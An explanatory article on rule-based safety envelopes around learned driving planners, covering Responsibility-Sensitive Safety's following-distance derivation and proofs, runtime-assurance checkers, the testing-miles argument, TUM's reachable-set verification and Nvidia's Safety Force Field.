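# Rule-based safety envelopes around learned driving policies, and what they teach about guardrails for AI agents

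## What a safety envelope is and why one is put around a learned driver

In automated driving, a safety envelope is the set of situations and actions that explicit rules permit a vehicle. Software trained on data chooses how to drive, and a simpler program intervenes only when a choice falls outside the envelope, either blocking it or substituting a safer action. The best-known such rules are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, published in 2017. RSS uses a formula for following distance instead of the two-second rule that learner drivers memorise, and it adds rules for situations such as merging and right of way.

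### Sensing, planning and acting

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), the paper that introduced RSS, splits the work of an automated vehicle into three stages. Sensing turns the output of cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into an estimate of where the road is and who else is on it. Planning is deciding what to do, from changing lanes down to overtaking one particular car. Acting converts that decision into steering, throttle and braking. Control theory handles acting well, so nearly all the argument is about sensing and planning.

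In a traditional design, separate teams build the stages as separate modules. A learned planner, or learned policy, gets its choices from training. The simplest method is behaviour cloning, in which developers train a neural network on recordings of human drivers until its output matches what the drivers did. Its known weakness is that a small deviation takes the car into situations that are rare in the recordings. The network's next output is worse there, and the errors compound until the car leaves its route or hits something. Newer systems keep more internal structure (maps, tracked objects, predictions of what others will do), but developers train all of it together to improve the final plan. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed this literature up to June 2026 and found that the evidence for safety was mostly benchmark scores, with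 very little formal proof.

### A planner proposes and a checker decides

The idea of getting a guarantee from a system that includes a component nobody can verify is older than learned driving. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates it with two sorting programs, a slow one with a proof of correctness and a fast, complicated one without. A small verified component lets the fast program rearrange the items but never add, delete or alter one. It then checks in one pass that the output is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program overruns its time limit, the slow program sorts the items instead. The result is correct whatever the fast program does. Sha notes that a person could do the sorting instead and the proof would still hold.

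A driving plan can't be checked for correctness the way a sorted list can, because many different plans are acceptable and nobody can define the correct one. For control systems, Sha proposes a weaker test that allows a command if it would leave the system in a state from which a simple, trusted controller could still recover. Engineers call this the Simplex architecture. The Boeing 777 uses a similar design, in which sophisticated new control software operates within the limits of a second controller that uses the 747's older, simpler control laws.

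In a car, the learned planner proposes a trajectory and the checker compares it with the envelope. If the trajectory lies outside the envelope, the vehicle carries out a fallback, such as braking to a stop. The fallback can drive much less well than the planner. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats this asymmetry as fundamental, because the fallback needs only a simple, verified way of keeping or regaining safety.

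The envelope has to exclude some situations in which nothing has gone wrong yet, because an accident may already be unavoidable. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything but can't brake in time. The paper therefore defines a safe set as a set of states that all satisfy the safety constraints and that the system, under a given control law, never leaves once it is inside. A checker has to act while the fallback can still work, so detecting collisions in progress is not enough.

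Hobbs and colleagues open with an incident from May 2016 in which this timing worked. A student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up with less than 3,000 feet to spare. The pilot was the unverified controller in this case, and the system worked without a model of the pilot's mental state.

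### Why engineers can verify the checker

One reason to put a separate checker around a learned driver is that the checker might be small enough to prove correct. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a full proof of correctness. The kernel has about 10,000 lines of code, and its proof took about 200,000 lines and 25 to 30 person-years. If a kernel that size takes that much work, nobody is going to verify an entire self-driving system. Checking a trajectory is also easier than finding one, because the planner has to search a vast number of trajectories for a good one, while the checker only evaluates the one the planner proposes.

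Neural networks are also hard to verify because a proof needs a specification to check them against. Developers train a network to recognise pedestrians because nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels are pedestrians.

Direct proofs about learned driving exist, but much remains to be proved. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) computed how far the output of four steering networks could drift under fog, night and low sun, for every strength of the disturbance between a clear image and a fully degraded one, a range no test campaign could cover. But the networks had only 5,152 to 101,888 neurons and controlled only steering, while the simulated car held a constant 20 miles per hour. Because larger networks are harder to verify, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a larger one and verified only the small ones. They also excluded the intersections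 on their urban route from every measurement.

With a separate checker, engineers also need not repeat the safety verification when they replace or retrain the planner, as Hobbs and colleagues point out. This holds under conditions that are easy to violate by accident. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) sets them out exactly. The planner must control the steering and brakes only through the checker. The checker must also be right about the whole set of actions it would permit, which is stricter than being usually right about each action it sees.

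The second condition matters because planners retry. Suppose a checker wrongly admits an unsafe action 5 percent of the time, and the planner submits another candidate after each rejection. If the errors are independent, the chance that some unsafe action gets through after *k* unsafe candidates is 1 − (1 − 0.05)^*k*. That is 40 percent after ten tries and 92 percent after fifty, even if no one intends harm. If the checker instead certifies the whole permitted set at once, the number of tries doesn't affect the risk. Wan and colleagues proved that the chance of a safety violation over a run is then at most the chance that the permitted set contains an unsafe action, added up over all steps, plus the chance that the design-time safety argument, including the one for the fallback, is wrong. This bound doesn't depend on the planner, so it holds even for one built to cause a crash.

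A checker that applies a fixed formula, as RSS does, has no random error of its own, so all the statistical risk lies in its estimates of where things are and how fast they are moving. Jackson and colleagues think this undermines the claim that such a checker is verifiable, because RSS relies on the car's full perception system, neural networks included, and they consider that system too complex to verify. The objection seems right but limited, since engineers can still verify the rule and the code that applies it. They need a separate argument for the inputs.

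### The testing-miles argument

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues motivated RSS by arguing that driving a car until its record shows it is safe cannot work instead of a safety envelope. They put the risk of a fatal accident at about one in a million per hour of human driving. They assumed society would tolerate self-driving cars only if the rate were a thousand times lower, or one in a billion per hour. At an average of 30 miles per hour, a million hours is 30 million miles and a billion hours is 30 billion.

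Those figures rest on a short lemma. If an accident has a small probability *p* in each hour, independently of the other hours, and a tester drives for 1/*p* hours, the chance of seeing no accident is at least *e*⁻², or about 13.5 percent. That bound is loose, and for probabilities this small the true figure is close to 37 percent. A car that falls short of the standard will therefore quite often produce the same clean record as a car that never crashes, so 30 billion miles is closer to a minimum than to a sufficient test.

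According to the paper, changing one line of the planning code restarts the count, because nobody can know whether the change introduced a new failure. Replaying old recordings doesn't help, since other drivers would have reacted differently to the new planner. Simulation has the same problem, because a simulator that perfectly predicts the old planner's accident rate might still not model how people respond to an odd manoeuvre that only the new planner makes, once in a hundred million times.

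Mobileye has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells the alternative to all this driving. In *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All* (2017), Shashua, the company's chief executive, told the industry that there were "no alternatives" to RSS and dismissed boasts about test mileage. But the arithmetic doesn't depend on Mobileye. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, starts from the recorded American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about a third of the rate implied by Mobileye's round numbers. To show with 95 percent confidence that a car is no worse than that, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. Estimating the rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles. Extending the first calculation to a car a thousand times safer gives about 275 billion miles, so Mobileye's figure of 30 billion is, if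 anything, too low. Jackson and colleagues also agree that a change to the code invalidates the mileage driven on the earlier version.

Two parts of the argument are weaker than they look. The first is the claim that changing the software restarts the mileage count. In a December 2025 post to a system-safety mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher objected to treating mileage as the only evidence about a car. Developers have other grounds for confidence before the first test drive, and the miles add to those. On this view, a one-line change would seldom erase all of that confidence. The objection is stronger for hand-written code than for a learned planner, because retraining can alter every weight in the network and no engineer can read off which behaviours changed.

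The other is the thousandfold target, which is the main reason the required distance is as long as 30 billion miles. The RSS paper assumes this target by analogy with airbags and aircraft and gives little argument for it. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. That is under 1 percent of 30 billion, and at the rate of 4 million miles a week that Waymo gave in an earlier update, the full distance would take about 144 years. But it is almost exactly the distance Kalra and Paddock asked for to show parity with human drivers on deaths. It doesn't meet their test as it stands, because the test requires no deaths and Waymo's published tables count deaths only within a wider category of serious injury or worse. If the restart argument is right, only the miles since the last software change would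 count.

Road testing works well as evidence about the more common kinds of crash. Kalra and Paddock estimated that a few million miles could be enough for injuries. Waymo's own figures show 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for its human benchmark. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study that found 1.28 crashes of all kinds per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. The case for an envelope therefore rests on the rarest and worst outcomes, and on planners that change faster than anyone can test them.

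### Broken parts and bad decisions

A frozen brake computer and a planner that pulls out into too small a gap can cause the same crash, but engineers deal with them separately. Functional safety covers hardware failures and software bugs, and the car industry has a long-standing standard for it, ISO 26262. Nominal safety, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call it, is about whether the vehicle makes safe decisions when everything works as designed. RSS addresses only nominal safety.

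The 2017 claim that no standard for nominal safety existed is out of date. ISO 21448 now covers hazards that arise when nothing has malfunctioned, and Ghalan and colleagues list further standards for AI components and for autonomous products as a whole. They also note that all these standards rely on somebody being able to enumerate the ways a component might fail, and that the best-performing learned policies are the least suited to this. An envelope avoids the problem for the planner's decisions, but the checker's own hardware and code can still fail and need functional safety in full.

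### Conditional guarantees

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed RSS to guarantee that a car will not cause an accident, provided that certain assumptions hold, for instance about how hard vehicles can brake and how quickly they respond. They rule out a guarantee of no collisions because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, surrounded by other vehicles, cannot ensure that none of them will hit it.

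A promise of this form is a conditional guarantee, like the weight limit on a bridge. Engineers calculate that the bridge will carry any lorry under 20 tonnes if its steel is sound. Even if the calculation is correct, the bridge can collapse under a 30-tonne lorry or because the steel has rusted. Similarly, Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee derived from a model of a vehicle no longer holds when the real vehicle differs significantly from the model. The first question to ask about any safety envelope is therefore whether its assumptions are true.

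A safety envelope must also let the car drive usefully. Jackson and colleagues observe that a monitor can prevent every collision by never letting the car move. Guan and colleagues describe a milder version, in which an overcautious monitor makes the car freeze or crawl. They also note that a monitor that is too lenient filters out very little.

Making a checker less likely to permit unsafe actions can also make it block more safe ones, and better engineering of the checker can't always remove this conflict. Wan and colleagues proved a limit for cases where two situations look identical to the sensors but require different decisions. Suppose a flurry of snow and a motorcycle give the same lidar readings. If the checker's risk of permitting an unsafe action when the motorcycle is there must be at most 1 percent, it can let the car continue through the snow at most 1 percent of the time.

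## Deriving a safe distance and proving that it works

RSS starts from the duty of care in tort law, which governs compensation for harm. Under this duty, anyone doing something that could injure others must take reasonable care. No statute defines what is reasonable on the road. Courts decide that case by case, and their answer changes over time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted one interpretation of the duty exact enough for a computer to follow and an engineer to check.

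### From the duty of care to five rules

A car can't have a duty to make accidents impossible, since a car boxed in on a motorway can't stop others from hitting it. This can happen on any motorway with more than two lanes, and a car can be sure of avoiding it only by staying parked. Human drivers rely on assumptions about how badly other people will behave, and RSS expresses such assumptions as numbers. For example, drivers leave room in case the car in front brakes suddenly, but not in case the car alongside swerves into them for no reason.

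Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted their interpretation to be sound, useful and efficiently verifiable. Sound here means that it agrees with how people already understand the duty. To be useful, it must not make the car drive so defensively that it confuses other drivers. For example, if a careful lane change meant moving into a gap so large that nobody else needs to adjust their speed, the car would block the road in most countries. Verification is difficult because a harmless-looking manoeuvre might start a chain of events that ends, much later, in a crash that is the car's fault, and no checker could trace every such chain. The researchers therefore looked for rules that keep a car safe indefinitely as long as it obeys them at each moment.

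They began with five pieces of common sense:

1. Don't run into the back of another vehicle.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something other people give you, never as something you can take.
4. Take extra care where you can't see far.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing a different one, you have to.

A computer can't apply any of these as they stand. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, explains that each must become a condition paired with a response. The car must be able to test the condition from present positions and speeds alone. The response is a way of driving, usually braking, that avoids a collision if the car begins it while the condition holds. Once someone has proved that the response works, the car can use current measurements to confirm that it can still avoid a collision. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated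 Driving* (2023) describes the same arrangement as a contract for a black box, because the proof doesn't depend on how the vehicle picks its actions.

### The following distance, term by term

Emergency braking systems have traditionally relied on time to collision, which is the gap divided by the difference in speed. This measure does not account for what would happen if the car in front braked. *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018) gives the example of a car driving at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) behind one driving at 9.99. A system that brakes when the time to collision falls to two seconds would do nothing until the gap was 2 centimetres.

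The RSS distance is designed for that possibility. The table defines its symbols and gives values for a worked example in which both cars travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h, or 56 mph).

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| v | Speed of the rear car | 25 m/s |
| u | Speed of the front car | 25 m/s |
| ρ | Response time of the rear car | 1 s |
| a | Hardest acceleration of the rear car during its response time | 3.5 m/s² |
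| b | Least braking the rear car will apply after that | 4 m/s² |
| B | Hardest braking the rear car must allow for from the front car | 8 m/s² |

Suppose the front car brakes at B. For a time ρ the rear car has not yet reacted, and in the worst case it is accelerating at *a* throughout. It covers vρ + ½aρ², which is 25 + 1.75 metres, and its speed rises to v + aρ, or 28.5 m/s. A vehicle that brakes steadily needs a distance equal to the square of its speed divided by twice its braking rate, so the rear car needs a further 28.5² ÷ 8, about 101.5 metres, to stop. The front car also moves forward while it brakes, by u²/2B, or about 39.1 metres, and the rear car can count on that extra room. The safe distance d is therefore:

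d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B

In the example, d = 25 + 1.75 + 101.5 − 39.1, or about 89 metres. If the result is negative, as it can be when the front car is much faster, the formula sets d to zero.

At 25 m/s, a car takes 3.6 seconds to travel 89 metres, while the two-second rule gives a distance of 50 metres. About 25 of the 89 metres are there because the rear car might be speeding up when the front car brakes. For the cars driving at 10 and 9.99 m/s, the same limits give a safe distance of 28 metres. The safe distance depends heavily on the limits, and choosing them is a separate problem.

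The response time ρ covers everything between the event and the braking, so it depends on the car's computing as well as its brakes. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz, 2026) applies RSS to a car that sometimes hands its trajectory planning to a remote server over a wireless link, which lengthens ρ. While the server is planning, the car tests the situation with the longer response time. If the situation fails, the car tests it again with the onboard response time plus the time needed to switch back. If it passes this second test, the car only prepares to switch; otherwise, the car takes back the planning and responds as RSS prescribes.

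The formula compares where the two cars stop, so the proof also has to show that they can't touch earlier. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do this by comparing speeds. The rear car's speed rises and then falls at b, while the front car's speed falls at the greater rate B. If the speeds are ever equal, the front car is slower from then on, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end. Hasuo also proved this by checking the four possible patterns of the two speeds, and pointed out that the argument depends on b being smaller than B. If the follower brakes harder than the leader, the gap can be smallest partway through the braking, and the cars can collide even when the starting gap satisfies the formula.

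The approach doesn't require cars to brake at a constant rate. *Vision Zero* replaces the fixed rates with any pair of braking profiles, which describe how each car's speed falls over time, and calls a gap safe if both cars can follow their profiles to a stop without touching. The purpose was to support a system that brakes early and gently on behalf of a human driver.

### Dangerous situations and the proper response

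Under RSS, a following situation is dangerous whenever the gap is shorter than the safe distance, even if no crash is imminent. As soon as the gap becomes too short, the rear car must begin the proper response. During its response time, it may do anything except accelerate harder than *a*. After that, it must brake at *b* or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Once stopped, it may not move off while the situation is still dangerous. The front car must not brake harder than *B*.

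The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions is an induction, which means that it shows the car is safe at the start and that each safe stretch leads to another:

1. When the rear car first moves off, it hasn't hit anything. The situation is not dangerous either, because the proper response forbids moving off in a dangerous one.
2. Take any later moment at which the situation is not dangerous. If it never becomes dangerous again, there is no collision, since the gap has to become unsafe before the cars can touch.
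3. If it does become dangerous, the gap was still safe just before. By the definition of the safe distance, the rear car then has room to react late, brake and stop, so it doesn't hit the front car while it responds.
4. The response ends when the gap is safe again or when the rear car has stopped. A stopped car can't run into the car ahead, and it moves off only when the situation is no longer dangerous. Either way the argument returns to step 2.

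This covers a drive of any length, and the car never has to predict further ahead than its own next stop.

Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked the result with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. Their proof relies on showing that, at every moment of the drive, if both cars braked, the rear car at b and the front car at B, the rear car would stop behind the front car. They also proved that the safe distance is the shortest possible, since with any smaller gap some behaviour within the stated limits ends in a collision. Designers can therefore reduce the 89 metres only by making milder assumptions or giving the car a better response, such as the swerving that Hasuo mentions as one extension.

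A simulation by Strauss and Mitsch shows how little margin for error this leaves. In their worst case, the rear car's faulty controller kept accelerating for one time step after it should have begun the proper response, and the car hit the one ahead.

### Checking one neighbour at a time

A car on a real road has many neighbours, and RSS lets it deal with each one separately. For each car ahead, the proper response sets an upper limit on the ego vehicle's acceleration, and the ego vehicle obeys the lowest limit. Braking harder than one neighbour requires never breaks the limit for another. The ego vehicle's duty to the car behind doesn't conflict with these limits, because it only forbids braking harder than B, and b is smaller than B. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this a star-shape calculation. The number of checks grows in proportion to the number of neighbours, and the inductive proof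 works pair by pair.

Adding a small rule that seems considerate, such as speeding up a little when another car approaches fast from behind, would break this proof. A car between a tailgater and a braking car would then have to accelerate and brake at once. To resolve the conflict, the software would have to consider all the vehicles together, which takes far more computing, and the safety guarantee would need a different kind of proof.

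The RSS paper argues in ordinary prose that its duties never conflict. In *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020) point out that RSS states its distances in equations but doesn't state its rules in any formal logic. In their view, without such a logic no one can reason formally about whether the rules are consistent and what follows from them.

### Moving sideways and meeting oncoming traffic

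Two cars can collide only if they are too close both along the road and across it, so in full RSS a situation is dangerous only when both distances are unsafe. To calculate the safe sideways distance, RSS assumes that both cars accelerate sideways towards each other, up to a set limit, for the response time, and then brake until neither is moving sideways. They must end up at least μ apart, where μ is a small allowance. RSS ignores the slight wobble of a car in its lane, because no car can hold its sideways speed at exactly zero.

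With illustrative limits of 0.2 m/s² for sideways acceleration and 0.8 m/s² for sideways braking, and a response time of one second, two cars holding their lanes perfectly need 0.25 metres between them, plus μ. If one starts to drift towards the other at 1 m/s, they need about 2.1 metres plus μ.

The required response depends on which distance, lengthways or sideways, became unsafe last. Cars driving side by side are already too close lengthways, so danger begins when one of them moves across, and the proper response is to stop moving sideways. Cars in the same lane are already too close sideways, so danger begins when the gap between them gets too short, and the follower must brake. A driver who cuts in recklessly therefore has to correct it, while a car holding its lane has no sideways movement to stop. That car relies on the other driver to stop, and the rule won't prevent a sideswipe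 if the other driver keeps coming. A follower can prevent a rear-end collision by itself, as long as the car in front stays within its braking limit.

Rule 5 adds some protection when the other driver isn't responding properly. The ego vehicle predicts that the other car will keep its current acceleration and looks for a manoeuvre that avoids the crash. If there is one that breaks no duty to anybody else, the ego vehicle must take it. Mobileye's *responsibility sensitive safety* gives the example of veering into the next lane when an object suddenly appears, even if that breaks the rules about lane lines.

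Oncoming traffic needs another formula, because a car coming the other way keeps closing the gap while it brakes. RSS assumes that both cars accelerate towards each other for the response time and then brake to a stop, so the safe distance is the sum of their stopping distances. With the limits from the worked example, two cars each travelling at 25 m/s need about 257 metres between them. The paper assumes that the car on the wrong side of the road brakes harder than the other.

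The same rule covers a car that rolls back down a hill or reverses quickly into a parking space. When two cars are moving towards each other, both have to brake, and the one behind is not automatically to blame. Strauss and Mitsch also verified the oncoming rule by machine. They left the sideways rule for later work because their method doesn't carry over directly to sideways movement, which can change direction without a stop in between.

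### Right of way

Where routes cross or merge, "in front" and "behind" no longer have an obvious meaning. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat two cars on such routes as safely apart lengthways if any of these is true:

- The car without priority can still stop before it enters the other car's route, even if it accelerates for its response time first.
- One car is ahead of the other, and the one behind can stop in time if the one ahead brakes hard.
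- The two cars can't reach the same spot at the same time, however they accelerate and brake within their limits.

Which car must brake depends on which could still have stopped just before the situation became dangerous. If the car without priority could have stopped short, it must brake, and the car with priority may drive on normally. The driver with priority therefore assumes that others will give way whenever they can. A car from a side road may still merge ahead of traffic that has priority if that traffic has room to stop. Without this permission, the car might never be able to merge in dense traffic.

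A green light gives a driver priority, but the driver must still brake for a car from the red route that is stuck in the middle of the junction, if there is enough distance to stop. When the ego vehicle can't determine which route another car will take, it must satisfy the rule for every possible route.

Some places, such as car parks, have no routes. There, RSS predicts paths as arcs, assuming limits on how quickly a car can change its speed and the tightness of its turn. It still defines braking by the ego vehicle's own path, because if the response depended on where the other car was, two neighbouring cars could require contradictory manoeuvres.

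### Pedestrians and hidden road users

RSS gives pedestrians their own limits on movement and their own priority, and on a residential street they have priority over cars. The paper assumes that someone standing there could set off in any direction, and it allows half a second of delay and 2 m/s² for both speeding up and slowing down. The person could then cover 50 centimetres before stopping, so the car must be able to stop outside a circle of that radius around them.

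For a pedestrian running at 10 km/h, the paper says that cars shouldn't enter the person's path within roughly 15 metres. It says it uses the same limits, but the calculation that gives 50 centimetres for the standing pedestrian gives only about 5 metres for the runner. The 15-metre figure looks like a mistake, though it errs on the side of caution.

The assumption is very different for someone waiting on the pavement at a red pedestrian light. The car has priority and may assume the person will stay put, so it can pass at normal speed. If the person steps out while the car is still at a safe distance, the car must brake. If the car is already too close to stop in time, RSS does not hold it responsible.

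Hidden road users are harder to deal with. RSS lets the car assume a top speed for hidden vehicles, which depends on the place and on who has priority. If the car had to assume that every hidden spot contained a vehicle moving in the worst possible way, it could never pull out beside a building, because a fast enough vehicle somewhere down the hidden road could always reach it. The car must also avoid surprising others who can't see it, for instance by driving unreasonably fast.

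The paper handles a child behind a parked car the same way, by letting the car assume that a hidden pedestrian won't suddenly cut in front of it, which is a strong assumption to make about a child. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2023) notes that the RSS publications describe it as too defensive to slow down as if a person could emerge from every hidden spot. The RSS publications give criteria for when the car is not responsible for hitting a pedestrian who does emerge, but they don't state the assumptions behind those criteria or how they assess the remaining risk.

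RSS also lets a car assume that the vehicle ahead is keeping its own safe distance from whatever is in front of it. Without this assumption, a follower would have to allow for a stationary vehicle hidden just beyond the car ahead. At 30 m/s, with very strong braking of 10 m/s², that would require a gap of about 45 metres, which the paper rejects because people often drive closer. This is a weak reason, since the ordinary following formula already requires 116 metres at that speed with the limits from the worked example.

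The assumption can fail if the car ahead swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle, which the follower then hits. RSS permits the follower to make this assumption, and the driver who swerved is not in the collision, so the paper finds no clearly responsible party.

### What the proofs establish

The result for following another car requires the least cooperation. A car that always makes the proper response will never rear-end the car in front, provided that the front car brakes no harder than B and doesn't reverse. The rear car must also react within ρ and be able to brake at b.

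Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that no collisions happen if every road user follows the rules. They proved this first for roads with parallel lanes, then for the full rules, including the rule for hidden road users. The extension is an induction on distance. Two road users within 10 centimetres of each other can always see each other. If two others are further apart and can't see each other, there must be a third between them who is responding properly to both. From this the paper concludes that the first two also behave properly towards each other, as if nothing blocked their view. As written, the argument covers only views blocked by another road user, but the paper's first example of a blocked view is a building or fence.

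It follows that when two road users collide in plain view of each other, at least one of them broke the rules. The paper defines whoever broke the rules as responsible, so the claim that an RSS car never causes an accident is partly true by definition. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) notes that this definition can assign responsibility wrongly when a driver departs from the proper response in a way that turns out to help other road users.

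The proofs cover only the car's decisions, so a car can still crash if its brakes fail or it doesn't detect the vehicle ahead. *Vision Zero* estimates that such failures would affect fewer than 1 percent of dangerous situations, and that the rules would therefore eliminate at least 99 percent of accidents if everyone followed them. It calls the estimate reasonable but gives no data for it.

Each rule also needs a proof for a particular kind of driving situation, and Hasuo notes that the number of such situations is huge. Proofs remain valid, so the collection of proved rules can only grow. Until it covers every situation, Hasuo suggests leaving the ordinary driving software in control wherever no rule applies.

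## Choosing between a fixed formula and computed reachable sets

A car can evaluate a formula like the RSS following distance almost instantly, but someone has to derive and prove a formula for each kind of situation. The main alternative is for the car to compute all the positions that each other road user could reach in the next few seconds, called its reachable set, and to plan around them. The car repeats this calculation many times a second.

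### Checking a plan against every lawful movement

Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) developed a method of this kind, called set-based online verification. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, describe how it works with any planner, learned or not. The planner proposes a comfortable trajectory based on what other drivers will probably do. The checker then takes these steps:

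1. It computes every position that each road user could reach at each moment while obeying traffic law.
2. It finds the last moment at which the car could still abandon the proposed trajectory and avoid all those positions.
3. From that moment, it plans a fail-safe manoeuvre, by braking or swerving, that ends in a state where the car can stay safe indefinitely.
4. If it succeeds, the car may follow the proposal up to that moment, with the fail-safe manoeuvre stored in case it is needed. If it fails, the car continues on the trajectory it verified in the previous cycle, including the stored manoeuvre at its end.

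The car starts from a standstill, which is safe, so it always has a verified trajectory to follow. The RSS proof uses the same kind of induction.

Reachable sets grow quickly, and a proposed trajectory will often enter one a few seconds ahead. If the checker rejected every such trajectory, the car would hardly move. The checker requires only the first stretch to be clear, because it will normally have verified a new plan before the car reaches the end of that stretch.

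The method still relies on a formula. The computation covers only a finite time, so the fail-safe manoeuvre has to end in a state already known to be safe, such as being far enough behind the vehicle in front. In the notation of the RSS formula, Pek and Althoff's distance is vρ + v²/2b − u²/2B, which is the RSS distance with *a*, the acceleration during the response time, set to zero. They also accept a shorter distance if the car can swerve into a free lane. For two cars at 25 m/s, with braking limits of 4 and 8 m/s² and their reaction time of 0.3 seconds, stopping in lane requires 47 metres. Swerving requires about 6 metres at their sideways acceleration limit of 8 m/s², or 11 metres at half that limit.

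Gentle fail-safe braking makes the check stricter because the car takes longer to reach a safe state. The checker then has to predict further ahead, where the reachable sets are larger. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) uses a braking deceleration of 4 m/s² as a compromise between comfort and overcaution.

In a 2020 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Pek, Manzinger, Koschi and Althoff tested the method in simulations built from data they had recorded on drives in Munich. According to TUM's *The accident preventers* (2020), the software computed reachable sets three to six seconds ahead, using simplified models of road users to save time. The models can move more freely than real cars and people, so their reachable sets include every position a real road user could reach and some that none could. The simplification can therefore make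 the checker too cautious but not too lenient. Althoff said the software prevented accidents, brought the car to a safe stop in emergencies and did not make it drive worse.

Pek and Althoff also tested the method in 127 drives with a BMW, all without a collision. For one drive, they wrote a deliberately bad planner that chose random speeds, weaved and ignored a foam car in its lane. The checker let the BMW reach about 10 m/s, then took over and stopped it directly in front of the foam car. In another test, a simulated car cut in from the left and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. The verification took 26 milliseconds.

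The researchers recorded a human driver on four commuter-hour trips and later ran the checker on the driver's choices to see how often it would intervene in ordinary traffic. On the trip with the most interventions, the checker failed to verify 101 of 6,157 moments, or 1.64 percent. The researchers judged 47 of these failures justified, mostly because the driver was following too closely. Of the 54 false alarms, 33 arose because the software lacked the right-of-way rules and 14 because its numerical solver failed. The longest false alarm would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by about 30 percent. These results are encouraging, but the checker wasn't controlling the car, so the test couldn't show how other drivers would have reacted to its braking.

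Pek and Althoff's safety guarantee, like that of RSS, depends on assumptions about other road users. They argue that RSS can't give strong guarantees because it assumes that others follow common-sense rules, but their own guarantee assumes that others obey the law. If a crash happens anyway, they say they can prove that someone else broke the law. Their method still differs from RSS because it takes its definition of permitted behaviour from written traffic law and can adjust its predictions when a particular road user misbehaves, but the difference is smaller than they suggest.

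### Nvidia's Safety Force Field

In March 2019 the chipmaker Nvidia published a safety model called the Safety Force Field. *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019) gives each road user a safety procedure. A car's procedure is to brake firmly to a stop while reducing its sideways movement. One schedule sets the minimum braking at each moment, and another sets the maximum. The car's claimed set is the space it could occupy at each moment until it stops, if it brakes within those limits.

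The rule is that claimed sets must not intersect. When two are about to intersect, and for as long as they do, each road user must carry out its safety procedure or do something at least as good. A car that brakes within its two schedules never enlarges its claimed set, so if everyone starts in time, sets that were apart stay apart and the cars inside them can't touch.

The "at least as good" requirement replaces many of the separate cases in RSS. The software checks whether each combination of steering and braking reduces the overlap at least as much as the safety procedure would. When one car follows another too closely, the front car would not reduce the overlap by braking, so it may drive on and the follower has to brake. The same test covers oncoming and crossing traffic.

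It also considers distances along and across the road together. Nistér and colleagues point out that this lets a car move diagonally into a slow, crowded lane before it is clear of the car behind in either direction. RSS would forbid this because it requires at least one of the two distances to be safe.

Nvidia puts right of way in a separate layer of software, so the collision check doesn't depend on reading a traffic light correctly. If a cyclist who should have given way is in the car's path, the car must still brake. Nvidia also leaves reaction time out of the basic constraints, so manufacturers have to add a margin for their own system's delay.

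Within about a week of the announcement, Mobileye accused Nvidia of copying RSS. Mobileye's *Innovation Requires Originality* (2019) called Nvidia's model "a close replica of RSS" with new terminology. It matched Nvidia's safety procedure to RSS's proper response and Nvidia's "critical moment" to the RSS danger threshold, and found all five of RSS's common-sense rules in Nvidia's paper. It also said that Nvidia had approached Mobileye about working together in 2018 and then backed out. Mobileye considered Nvidia's version inferior because, it said, Nvidia hadn't specified the safety procedure beyond one simple example.

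Nvidia at first declined to comment (Globes, *Shashua*, 2019). The next day, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a conference in Tel Aviv that Shashua was "wrong in this matter" (Baumer, *Nvidia and Mobileye Have the Same Goal, Different Approaches, Says Nvidia CEO*, 2019). Huang said that both companies used mathematics to prevent accidents, but with different methods, and that the field should encourage new ideas.

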